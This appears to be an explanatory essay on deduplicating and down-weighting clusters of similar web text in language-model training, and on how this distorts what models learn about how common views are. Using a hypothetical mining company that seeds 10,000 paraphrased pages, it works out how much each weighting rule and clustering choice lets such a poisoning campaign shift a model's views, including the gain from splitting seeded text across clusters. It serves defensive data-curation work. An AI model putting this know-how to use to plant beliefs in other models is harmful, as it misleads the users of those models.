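# Down-weighting large clusters of similar web text and what language models lose about how common views are

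## How repeated text on the web enters a model's training data

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, much of which is repetitive. Publishing software generates near-identical pages, news sites reprint each other's articles, and people who agree make the same point in their own words. Some publishers repeat a message on purpose. A *seeder* is a person or organisation that publishes many documents to change what future models believe or how they behave.

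One possible defence against people who flood the web with a claim to influence models is to give large *narrative clusters* less weight in training. A narrative cluster is a group of documents that make the same claim or tell the same story, whatever their wording. Posting more versions of a claim then has less effect. But a view that millions of people hold also produces a large cluster, and the cluster's size is part of the evidence that the view is common. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that down-weights narrative clusters in training and then tests how well the model estimates how many people hold each view. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related work on exact duplicates, data poisoning and opinion surveys.

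In a hypothetical case, a mining company wants models to state that its mine never polluted the river below it, so it pays for ten thousand web pages saying so, each worded differently and spread over many sites. In the same years, ten thousand people in the same country write on blogs, on forums and in letters to newspapers that public libraries should stay free, a view most of the population holds. A developer's software sorts the pages into two narrative clusters of 10,000 documents each. A *weighting rule* is a function w(n) that turns the number of documents in a cluster, n, into the cluster's total weight in training, so it gives these two clusters the same weight. If it cuts the company's campaign to a hundredth of its volume, it does the same to the library view. Telling the two apart requires information that the count doesn't contain, such as who wrote the pages and whether they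 wrote them independently.

### Why repetition raises probability

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose pretraining mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model produced by this stage, before any further training as an assistant, is called a *base model*.

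Repeating a passage in the training data raises the probability that a model gives to its wording. Suppose the words "the river below the mine is" continue with "clean" in a passages and with "polluted" in b passages, and let p be the probability that the model gives to "clean". Training on those passages reduces the loss −a log p − b log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = a/(a + b). With fifty passages of each kind, p is one half. Adding ten thousand seeded passages with "clean" raises p to 10,050/10,100, or 99.5%. Real models share what they learn across many contexts, and real text rarely has just two continuations of identical wording, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact number.

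In tests, the rate at which language models reproduce a passage rises more than proportionally with the number of exact copies in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often sequences from the training data appeared in the output. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. They counted only exact matches, mostly 100 characters long, so the result doesn't show what happens when ten pages make the same claim in ten different ways.

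Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 web documents and altered each one by swapping characters, dropping words, changing the capitalisation or translating it into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for several kinds of altered text, including translations, were no closer in direction to the original's than an unrelated document's was. In stronger models, the gradients for the original and its altered version pointed in similar directions, so a translation worked increasingly like a second copy. Kazdan and colleagues did not test pages that different people write from scratch, which differ from one another far more than a text differs from its translation. Still, the trend suggests that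 a seeder loses less influence by paraphrasing as models improve.

### From web page to training example

One of the mining company's pages must pass through several stages before it reaches a model. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full counts for a pipeline that the Chinese company Meituan built to process twelve years of Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. The pipeline first extracts the main text of each page, dropping menus, footers and advertisements, and keeps the pages that a classifier identifies as English. The number of remaining pages falls quickly in the stages that follow.

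| Stage | What the stage removes | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | – | 184.9 |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 41.4 |
| Address blacklist | Known spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| Rule-based filter | Pages with too few words, too many symbols and similar faults | 34.2 |
| Model-based filter | Low scores for writing, coherence, completeness or safety | 23.2 |
| Near-duplicate removal | Documents with heavily overlapping word sequences | 7.97 |
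| Semantic deduplication | Documents with very similar meaning | 6.42 |

More than three quarters of the raw crawl consisted of surplus identical copies. The quality filters do less to stop a seeder than their name suggests. Li and colleagues report that their model-based filter rejected pages mainly for faults of form, such as garbled or fragmented text, and not for factual errors or poor opinions, so a fluent page about a clean river would pass.

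The last stage is sampling, in which the developer draws the final training set from the remaining documents. In Li and colleagues' pipeline, a document's chance of selection rose with the value of its content and with its diversity score, which was lower for documents in densely packed regions. So a working pipeline already mildly down-weights such documents, to make training more efficient.

### Exact copies, near-copies and shared meaning

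Everything in that table after the filters depends on what counts as a repeat, and tests for repeats differ a good deal in what they detect.

Exact duplicates are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each document into a short code. Identical documents get the same code, but changing even one comma produces a different code. Developers can also look for long identical passages inside documents that otherwise differ. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* using a suffix array. This is a sorted list of every stretch of text that runs from some point in the collection to its end, so stretches that begin with the same passage appear next to each other. In C4, a widely used web dataset, they found a 61-word passage about wedding decoration repeated 61,036 times.

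Near-duplicates share most of their wording. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of short word sequences two documents have in common divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. Computing it for every pair is too slow, so developers use MinHash, which condenses each document into a signature of hash values and compares only documents whose signatures partly agree. In the version that Lee and colleagues built, which uses sequences of five tokens, two documents with Jaccard index s become candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This probability is more than 99% at s = 0.8 and about one in 2,300 at s = 0.5. They then confirmed matches by checking the edit distance between candidates. Most of the clusters they found in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. Much of this text was machine-made and identical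 except for the names of places, products or dates.

Neither test detects the mining company's campaign. "The mine has never harmed the river" and "tests downstream show no damage to the water" share no five-word sequence, and pairs of texts from a campaign written this way have a Jaccard index close to zero.

Catching this kind of repetition requires comparing texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) turned this into a practical method for web-scale data, first for images and then for text. They ran each document through a small language model to get its embedding, then sorted the embeddings into 11,000 groups with k-means, a standard algorithm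 that places each item with its nearest centre. Within each group, they compared every pair and treated those above a chosen similarity as duplicates. From each set of duplicates, they kept the document least similar to the group's centre and deleted the rest. The grouping serves only to reduce the number of comparisons. On a set of 440 million images, it cut them from about 10¹⁷ to under 10¹³. NVIDIA now documents the method as a ready-made step in its data tools.

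SemDeDup's similarity threshold determines whether it would find a narrative cluster. Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates, which are largely identical apart from small changes, from semantically redundant data, which come from different originals but overlap in meaning. Their method removed templated text with a name or location swapped when the threshold was strict, and began to remove some of a group of Nike shoe advertisements that shared no template when it was looser. The company's pages and the letters about libraries resemble the shoe advertisements.

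The method is also least accurate at loose thresholds. Li and colleagues checked matched pairs against labels from GPT-4o and found a false-positive rate of 37.5% in the top band of similarity, 0.99 to 1.00, and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. They responded with a points system that removes a document only when its score exceeds 10. Each match adds to the score, and closer matches add more, but even the closest adds only 8, so one match is never enough. This lowered the two rates to about 28% and 44%. However, a document with many loosely similar neighbours can still collect enough points to be removed, so both the letter-writers and the company risk losing documents simply because they belong to a big cluster.

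The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a three-stage deduplication process that uses content hashing, MinHash and edit distance. All three stages compare wording, so ten thousand competent paraphrases of the same text would be kept as separate documents.

### Why developers first removed duplicates

Lee and colleagues gave four early reasons for deduplication, none of which concerned seeders. Models trained on the standard datasets copied more than 1% of their unprompted output from memorised text, and deduplication cut that share tenfold. Test passages had leaked into the training data, which made models look better than they were. Smaller datasets cost less to train on. Models trained on deduplicated data also predicted text no worse than the others.

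Kandpal and colleagues added privacy to the reasons for deduplication. Their concern was an attacker who extracts personal data from a finished model, whereas a seeder plants text before training starts. Of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the one trained on a deduplicated version of C4 reproduced about twenty times less of its training text. Deduplication had by then become normal practice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that every publicly known model larger than its own, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either used some form of deduplication or was too poorly documented to tell. The reasons given for it have hardly changed since. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists wasted computation and memorisation, and adds that repeated documents contribute no new knowledge.

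That last claim is close to right for the repeats those teams were mostly removing. Lee and colleagues observe that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote a common source. A quarter of a million copies of a template are therefore evidence about publishing software and provide almost no information about what people think. The claim is weaker when texts are grouped by meaning rather than wording, because a cluster can then include texts from thousands of people who reached the same view separately, and the number of those people is a kind of knowledge.

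A deduplication method must also catch more duplicates if it is meant to resist seeders. A developer who only wants to save computing time can tolerate missed duplicates, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any technique efficient enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some. A seeder can study the technique and write pages to evade it.

### Removing copies and lowering their weight

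Developers can give repeated text less weight in training instead of deleting it. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) writes the training objective as a weighted sum over documents, Σ W(x) log P(x), where W(x) is the weight of document x and P(x) is the probability that the model gives it. "Hard" deduplication sets W to 1 for one document in each group and to 0 for the rest. The paper's "soft" method keeps every document and lowers W for text that closely resembles much of the corpus, although it also measures resemblance by word sequences. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) classes this kind of reweighting as a form of deduplication.

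Hard deduplication keeps only one of the library letters. Giving each letter a weight of 1/100 and sampling at random keeps about a hundred different letters, with their different arguments and examples. At a weight of 1/10,000, sampling keeps about one letter, which is nearly the same result as hard deduplication.

Developers can also combine the two. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, describes grouping near-duplicates by their overlapping 13-word sequences, deleting all but one document in each group, and recording each group's original size. The main benefit it reports is "controllable upsampling", meaning that once only unique documents were left, the developers could decide how often each should appear. They then gave more weight to documents that had had many copies, treating duplication as a rough sign of quality, up to a weight of 10 for those with more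 than a thousand copies.

If the library supporters all post the text of one petition instead of writing their own letters, that rule reduces ten thousand copies to one document with a weight of 10. The mining company's ten thousand paraphrases share too few 13-word sequences to match, so each counts as unique. Together they keep a weight of about 10,000, roughly a thousand times that of the petition.

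## What the frequency of a claim in text says about how many people hold it

The claims in the mining company's ten thousand pages and in the ten thousand letters about libraries are equally frequent in text, but very different numbers of people hold them. We can't tell whether the mine polluted the river from either how often the claim appears or how many people hold it.

*Text frequency* is how often a claim or view appears in a body of text. It can be a count of documents or a share of the documents that take a side on it. *Prevalence* is the share of people in a stated population who hold the view. *Truth* is whether the claim is correct, however many people believe it or write it down.

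How often a claim appears in text can easily differ from how widely people hold it. Most people who want libraries to stay free never publish anything about it, so a common view can leave little text. A few hundred committed people can fill forums with an opinion that almost nobody else shares. Many people falsely believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and the claim appears in text partly because science writers keep correcting it.

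A little arithmetic connects text frequency with prevalence. Suppose a share p of a population holds view A and everyone else holds view B. Holders of A publish a documents each on average, and holders of B publish b. The number of documents for A divided by the number for B is then

p/(1 − p) × a/b

If 20% of people hold A and each writes ten times as much as a person who doesn't, the ratio of text expressing A to the rest is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so A makes up 71% of the text. A seeder is the extreme case, where the share of people holding the view (p) is close to zero and the amount each writes relative to other people (a) is in the thousands.

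### The argument that down-weighting destroys knowledge

The case against shrinking large clusters rests on three premises:

1. The number of documents that express a view tracks its prevalence.
2. Models learn how common a view is from those numbers.
3. Nothing else in the training data supplies the same information.

If all three premises hold, a rule that shrinks large clusters removes knowledge that the model can't recover. If counts don't track prevalence, the model loses less. The last premise looks doubtful, because a single news report of an opinion poll can state that 70% of adults want free libraries, so a model could learn this without ten thousand letters. A later section covers how well models' answers match opinion surveys.

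The argument would work even if counts didn't equal prevalence, as long as common views usually appeared in more text than rare ones, because a model could learn to correct for a steady distortion. For the distortion to be steady, the ratio a/b has to be fairly stable across topics.

### Who does the writing

Pew Research Center (2019) analysed public tweets that US adults posted between June 2018 and June 2019. The median user never tweeted about national politics, and 69% did so once or not at all. Of the users with public accounts, 6% posted 73% of the tweets on national politics, which is about 42 times as many per person, on average, as the rest posted.

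A separate Pew Research Center analysis attributed 99% of political content in general to a quarter of US adult users. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online.

When a few users write most of the posts, counting posts gives a biased picture of opinion only if those users' views differ from everyone else's. If they held the same mix of views, their posts would work like a poll with a small sample. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) finds that people with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other post most about politics, while people nearer the centre post least. On Twitter (now X), political posting was highest among Democrats in 2020 and among strong Republicans in 2024. A model that estimated party support from the number of posts would show a swing even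 if nobody had changed their mind.

These figures cover one country and mostly one platform, and social media posts are only part of a web corpus. Still, there is little reason to expect people who write for blogs, news sites and company pages to be more representative of the public.

### What people leave unwritten

Some subjects also attract more writing than others. People publish about what is unusual, disputed or for sale, and much of ordinary life goes unrecorded. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) measured this kind of gap in medicine. It took 100 jargon terms of varying frequency from hospital discharge notes and estimated how many documents in Dolma, an open training corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, use each one in its medical sense. Because terms can be ambiguous ("CA" can stand for cancer or California), the study used GPT-4o to check samples of up to 500 documents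 per term and scaled the counts to match.

The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 100 terms, a correlation that low could easily be chance (p = 0.13). "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 Dolma documents. "GBM", for the brain cancer glioblastoma, appears 1,824 times in the notes and in about 204,000 Dolma documents. Doctors write "AVSS" about patients who are doing well, and few people publish articles about such patients. The notes come from a single hospital, and using a term is not the same as holding a view, so this is evidence by analogy. Still, it shows that public text can badly misrepresent what a large group of people write every day at work.

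In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear within 250 tokens of words for a racial or ethnic group, or for a sex, in the Pile, an 825 GB corpus of English text that several open models trained on. They could compare the counts with official US disease rates for 15 of the diseases. Of the five racial and ethnic groups compared, Indigenous Americans have the highest rate for 10 of the 15 diseases and the fewest mentions for 14.

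Part of this mismatch comes from the sizes of the groups. The number of mentions depends on how many patients a group has rather than on their share of the group. White Americans have a lower rate of diabetes than Indigenous Americans (860 against 2,350 per 10,000), but they far outnumber them, so even faithful reporting would produce more text about white patients. The same goes for opinions. A view that 90% of a small country holds may leave less text than one that 10% of a large country holds, so nobody can infer prevalence from a count without specifying the population.

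The comparison by sex is fairer because there are about as many men as women, and the counts do slightly better there. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the sex mentioned more often also has the higher rate for 11 of the 15 diseases, while choosing men every time would have been right for 9.

In their table, deafness is roughly five times as common as heart attack, but heart attack has nearly ten times as many mentions near words for men and women. Across all 15 diseases, the rank correlation between those mentions and the actual rates is about 0.33, which is positive but could be due to chance with so few diseases. The counts are also rough, because the method doesn't distinguish "white" as a description of a patient from "white" in "white blood cells".

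The premise that a claim appears more often in text when more people hold it isn't plainly false, but the relationship looks weak. The errors are large enough that ranking claims by frequency puts many pairs in the wrong order.

### Support for disputed claims

For beliefs, a share is a more natural measure than a count. Jia and colleagues estimated it for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They searched for documents containing both key terms of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and selected up to 100 per claim in which the terms appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The table gives their results for Dolma, with unclear documents excluded from the share.

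| Claim | Share of documents in support | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a diet) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 29% | 390 |
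| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 |
| MMS (a bleach solution) treats autism | 6% | 120 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

These percentages are shares of documents, not of people, so the fluoride figure does not mean that six in ten people think fluoride causes cancer. Most people have probably never considered the question, and doctors have little reason to publish a page denying the link until somebody asserts it. The claim about vaccines and autism has the most supporting documents in the table, but its share is only 31% because it became famous enough to attract a great many rebuttals. The share depends heavily on how much effort each side puts into writing.

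Estimates of support are noisy when they are based on few documents. For example, support for treating autism with MMS is 6% in Dolma but 58% in C4, where only about eight documents support it.

Even so, the 31% share is worth keeping because it shows that documents against the claim outnumber those for it by more than two to one, with about 102,000 against and 46,000 for. Suppose the clustering software puts each side into a single cluster, and the developer counts at most 1,000 documents from each. The share in support then rises from 31% to 50%. The limit is meant to reduce the influence of people who plant many copies of a claim, but here it would also cancel the advantage that doctors and journalists gained by correcting the claim so often.

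### One voice heard three times

People also misjudge how popular an opinion is when they hear it repeatedly. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on this. In one, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners, and then estimated what share of the state's homeowners agreed. The average estimate was 57% among students who read one comment from one person, 66% among those who read three comments from the same person, and 72% among those who read three comments from three people.

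Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure appears to compare the estimates themselves, since in this experiment the estimate was 66% when one person repeated a comment and 72% when three people spoke, a ratio of about 91%. Measured as a rise above the 57% that a single comment produced, repetition by one person had about 59% of the effect of three people, which is less than the 90% figure suggests but still substantial.

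In another experiment, students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party, and some saw it three times in what looked like a software fault. Those who saw the copies estimated support within the party at 44% on average, compared with 38% among the others. The effect held even among students who correctly reported that one person had written the message and that the copies were identical. Weaver and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, arguing that a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily and that people take this ease as a sign that many others share it.

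Prior knowledge helped students discount repetition, but only briefly. Repetition had no effect when students judged the Republican Party's position on abortion, which they already knew. Princeton students also ignored a fellow student's repeated calls for professional schools when they estimated support for the idea immediately. When they first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article, those who had read three comments from that student estimated higher support than those who had read one (4.4 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

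Judging how common an opinion is by how often one has heard it is sensible in daily life, where an opinion heard many times has usually come from many people. It fails when one speaker can easily repeat a message. The evidence for this habit comes from students judging mostly invented or unfamiliar questions, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But the training loss has no term for authorship either, so ten pages by one author and ten similar pages by ten authors change a model's parameters in much the same way, unless the text reveals who wrote it.

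### Whether models copy the counts

Chen and colleagues tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. They ranked groups by the probability each model assigned to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". The rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates at any model size. They usually correlated better with the counts in the Pile, especially for sex, but the correlation was weak and generally fell as the models grew. Chen and colleagues did not examine documents that state a disease's prevalence outright, which a model could also learn from.

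Jia and colleagues used 12 disputed claims to look for a link between training text and models' answers. They asked direct questions ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and loaded ones ("How does X cause Y?"). Four general-purpose models denied the false claim in 85% of their answers to direct questions and 54% of their answers to loaded ones. Jia and colleagues then scored each answer 0 for denial, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents in the training text and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents.

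The balance between supporting and opposing documents may matter more than the number of supporting ones. Only about 330 documents in Dolma support the claim about magnet therapy, but they outnumber the opposing ones, and none of the three models with public training data denied it. This is only a hint, because with 12 claims a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the balance does matter more, someone seeding a claim needs few documents on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

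In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would split the probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. Three smaller models showed no such preference, although on a second set of problems, models with 12 million parameters or more did. Models with a different architecture and between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 54.5% and 56.8%.

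Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the wrong ones his error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem. Comparing it with only one wrong solution overstates the effect three- to fourfold. A model that merely copies frequencies might give half its probability to the correct answer and spread the other half over ten errors. The correct answer would then be much more likely than any single error.

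The preference for correct solutions disappeared when the errors were consistent. If a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem, the model preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. Most of the shortfall below 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes a text more probable. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. When the errors were scattered, with four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the model still preferred the correct solution 36% of the time, whereas copying the frequencies in the text would give 20%. Consistent errors didn't always remove the preference, though. When one rule made only the first multiplication in each problem wrong, the model preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of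 pairs, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

A seeder's campaign resembles the consistent rule, since all ten thousand pages contain the same account of the river. Opinions resemble it too, because no calculation can show that libraries should be free, and people on each side tend to give the same few answers. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and are trained on much more varied text. But his results suggest that frequency has the most influence in the cases where down-weighting would change it.

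A model can also use the surrounding text to judge whether a claim is reliable. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on sequences of two facts. Usually both facts were correct, and otherwise both were random. The models learned to recognise from the first fact whether a sequence was reliable, and became less confident about the second when it wasn't. "True" here means only the most frequent answer for a subject in the training data, so reweighting that changed the most frequent answer would also change what the model treats as true. The surrounding text would also be little protection against someone who carefully plants a claim among accurate facts. If the mining company's pages give the right name for the town and the right date for the mine's opening, those facts make the claim about the river look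 more reliable.

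## Rules for weighting a cluster, and what each does to the balance between views

A developer who wants to limit seeded text without deleting it has to decide how fast a cluster's weight, w(n), should grow with the number of documents in it, n. Counting every document gives w(n) = n. Ordinary deduplication keeps one document from each cluster, so w(n) = 1. Other rules fall in between. A *cap* counts documents up to a fixed number k and ignores the rest, so w(n) = min(n, k). A power rule uses w(n) = nᵃ with an exponent a between 0 and 1, where a = ½ gives the square root. A logarithmic rule uses w(n) = log(1 + n), where the added 1 keeps a single document from having zero weight.

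A weighting rule is *sublinear* if doubling the number of documents in a cluster less than doubles the cluster's weight. The table shows how much weight a cluster gains under each rule when it grows from 9,000 documents to 18,000.

| Rule | w(n) | Gain in weight from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | n | 100% |
| Square root | √n | 41% |
| Logarithm | log(1 + n) | 8% |
| Cap of 5,000 | min(n, 5,000) | 0% |
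| Keep one | 1 | 0% |

In training, the developer divides the cluster's weight equally among its documents, so each gets w(n)/n. Under a square root, each document in a cluster of 10,000 has a weight of 1/100. The developer can then sample one in a hundred documents, or train on all of them and multiply each one's loss by 1/100. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, question the common assumption that these two methods are equivalent. They study languages with little text, where developers face the same choice.

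Square-root weights are already used for other purposes. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model that handles images and text, gives each scored token in a training sample a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of such tokens in the sample. Long samples then count for more than short ones, but less than in proportion to their length. In a comparison with 100 billion training tokens per version, the average score on image-and-text tasks rose from 61.81 to 62.54.

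### How a rule changes the ratio between two views

Suppose one view has nine times as many documents as another. Under a square root, its weight is three times as large, so its share of the text on the question falls from 90% to 75%. In general, for clusters of x and y documents, a power rule gives

log(w(x)/w(y)) = a × log(x/y)

If x and y are the sizes of the clusters for two views, a power rule with exponent a changes the log-odds between them from log(x/y) to a log(x/y). Only the ratio of the sizes matters, so with an exponent of 1/2, 90 documents against 10 and nine million against one million both become 3 to 1. A developer who knows the exponent can recover the original 9 to 1 from the weighted 3 to 1, which matters for calibration.

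Weighting each cluster by the logarithm of its size brings the training data closer to an even split as more people write about a question. A 90% share falls to 65% when the clusters hold 90 and 10 documents, to 57% when they hold 9,000 and 1,000, and to 54% when they hold nine million and one million.

A cap of k preserves the ratio between two clusters as long as both are smaller than k. Once both are larger, they have equal weight, and nobody can recover the original ratio from the weighted text.

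All these rules can change the balance even when there is no seeder, and they always shift it towards the view with fewer documents. Sometimes this makes the text more representative of how common the views are. In the earlier example, where 20% of the population produces 71% of the text, a square root lowers that share to 61%, slightly closer to the true 20%. But if most people hold the view with the most documents, the same rule can make the text less representative.

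### When the mining company adds its pages

Suppose 9,000 documents state that a mine polluted a river (view A) and 1,000 state that it did not (view B), all of about the same length. The mining company then adds 10,000 paraphrases of view B, and the clustering software puts them in B's cluster, which now has 11,000 documents. If each cluster is weighted by the square root of its document count, B's weight rises from 31.6 to 104.9 while A's stays at 94.9, so B's share of the total weight rises from 25% to 52.5%.

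| Rule | B's share before seeding | B's share after seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 10% | 55% |
| Square root | 25% | 52.5% |
| log(1 + n) | 43% | 50.5% |
| Cap of 5,000 | 16.7% | 50% |
| Cap of 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The cap of 1,000 prevents the company from having any effect, as would keeping one document from each cluster. But the cap had already distorted the balance before the company published anything, by turning text that ran 9 to 1 against the mine into an even split.

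Every rule gives B a share between 50% and 55% after the campaign (right-hand column), but the rules differ much more in B's share beforehand. Much of the apparent resistance to seeding comes from raising B's share towards half before the campaign starts. None of these rules could have kept B below half afterwards, because B's cluster is then the larger one and no rule here gives a larger cluster less weight than a smaller one.

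The rules' results differ more when the campaign is bigger. With a million paraphrases instead of ten thousand, B's share would be 99% with everything counted in full, 91% under a square root, 60% under the logarithm and still 50% under either cap.

The cap of 5,000 looks like a reasonable compromise in this example only because it happens to fall between the sizes of the two original clusters, so B starts at 16.7%, not far from its real share of the text. A cap tight enough to stop a campaign on a famous dispute can still let the seeder dominate a question that few people write about. If such a question has 90 documents for A and 10 for B, neither the cap of 5,000 nor the cap of 1,000 takes effect, and B starts at its true 10%. Ten thousand seeded documents then raise B to 98% under the cap of 5,000 and 92% under the cap of 1,000.

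### Where one cluster ends and the next begins

So far the software has put the company's pages in the same cluster as the 1,000 earlier documents that take its side. But the company's writers work from one brief and may use arguments that nobody else has used, so the software could put their pages in a separate cluster. With a cap of 1,000, A's cluster, B's original cluster and the company's cluster would then each have a weight of 1,000. B's side would have two of the three clusters, so its share would rise from 50% to 67%.

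The next table keeps the cap of 1,000 and the same 20,000 documents, and changes only how the software groups them.

| Grouping | B's share before seeding | B's share after seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded pages join B's cluster | 50% | 50% |
| Seeded pages form one cluster of their own | 50% | 67% |
| Seeded pages form ten clusters of 1,000 | 50% | 92% |
| A's documents form nine clusters of 1,000, and seeded pages join B's | 10% | 10% |
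| All documents about the river form one cluster | 10% | 55% |

The third row is worse than having no cap, which would have left B at 55%. Under sublinear weighting, doubling a cluster less than doubles its weight, so two halves weigh more separately than together, and anyone who can get their text split into several clusters gains weight. The square root has the same weakness. If the company's pages form a single cluster of their own, B's share under a square root is 58%, also more than with no weighting.

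The fourth row shows the result a developer would want. The people who blame the mine have written about different things, such as dead fish, court records and their own wells, and the software has sorted their pages into nine separate stories, while the company's pages all make the same point. The cap then leaves the honest balance alone and stops the campaign completely. It's not obvious how often this would happen. Independent writers probably do vary more than a hurried campaign, but a seeder who knows about the cap can ask for ten different stories instead of one. This is a reason to count independent sources instead of documents, as a later section discusses.

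In the last row, the software groups documents by topic, regardless of which side they take. If the developer samples at random within the cluster, the cluster shrinks but the balance between the views stays as it was in the raw text. This loses no information about the balance but offers no protection either.

B's final share ranges from 10% to 92% in this table, compared with 50% to 55% in the previous one. For this campaign, the choice of clustering software affects that share far more than the choice between a square root, a logarithm and a cap.

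### Caps and power rules for images

The clearest example of a cap in use is the dataset for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It contains about 400 million pairs collected from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, CLIP's developers searched for captions that matched any of roughly 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs for each query. MetaCLIP, a later project to reproduce the dataset openly, uses the same limit.

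The cap flattened the distribution only at the top, because a cap can remove excess examples of common subjects but can't add examples of rare ones. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that MetaCLIP's queries had an average of about 1,200 images each, far below the limit of 20,000. More than half had fewer than 50, including "gyromitra", a fungus, and "poke bonnet", a kind of hat.

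Parashar and colleagues also found the boundary problem. "Sneaker" and "running shoes" are separate queries, so the same kind of shoe can fill two allowances, much as the company's pages did when they formed their own cluster. Pictures retrieved for "keyboard" often also show a mouse and a computer, so capping that query changes how many pictures of mice and computers are included. A web page about the mine could likewise cover pollution, jobs and the local council, and a developer would have to decide which cluster to count it in.

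MetaCLIP's developers also had to adjust the cap, raising it to 170,000 for a collection of 2.5 billion pairs. The project page for *Meta CLIP 2*, which extends the method to 329 languages, explains that a cap chosen for English doesn't work for languages with less text. The team had noticed that the least frequent English concepts made up 6% of all pairs at several dataset sizes, so it looked for the cap that would keep that share at 6% in each language. A developer who caps narratives could set caps for large and small topics in a similar way. This would help with the obscure question above, where a cap of 1,000 was too loose. However, the team chose 6% because it fitted English image data, and nobody knows what the equivalent figure for opinions would be.

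Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Balance*, provide some theory for this. They describe the resampling in CLIP and MetaCLIP as one step of an algorithm that adjusts data until its categories have chosen shares. Here the categories are keywords. A word like "the" matches far more captions than "xylophone" does, and the adjustment moves their shares closer to equal. They prove that, with enough data, such balancing makes estimates from a sample less variable, assuming the chosen shares are the true shares in the population. Statisticians call this algorithm raking, and pollsters use it to make a sample match census figures for age or region.

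A tight cap moves views towards equal shares, which are accurate only if the population is evenly divided, and on most disputed opinions it isn't. A developer who had a good survey could balance the text to match its figures instead, but no such survey exists for most claims on the web.

Power rules have been tried on images too, and there the clusters rest on meaning. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) groups pictures by their embeddings with k-means and then sets the new size of each cluster to

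Sᵢ = T × cᵢᵃ / Σ cⱼᵃ

where cᵢ is the cluster's original size, T is the number of samples the developer wants in total, and the sum runs over all clusters. With a = 1 this is plain random sampling, and with a = 0 every cluster ends up the same size. For any exponent above 0, the clusters keep their order from largest to smallest.

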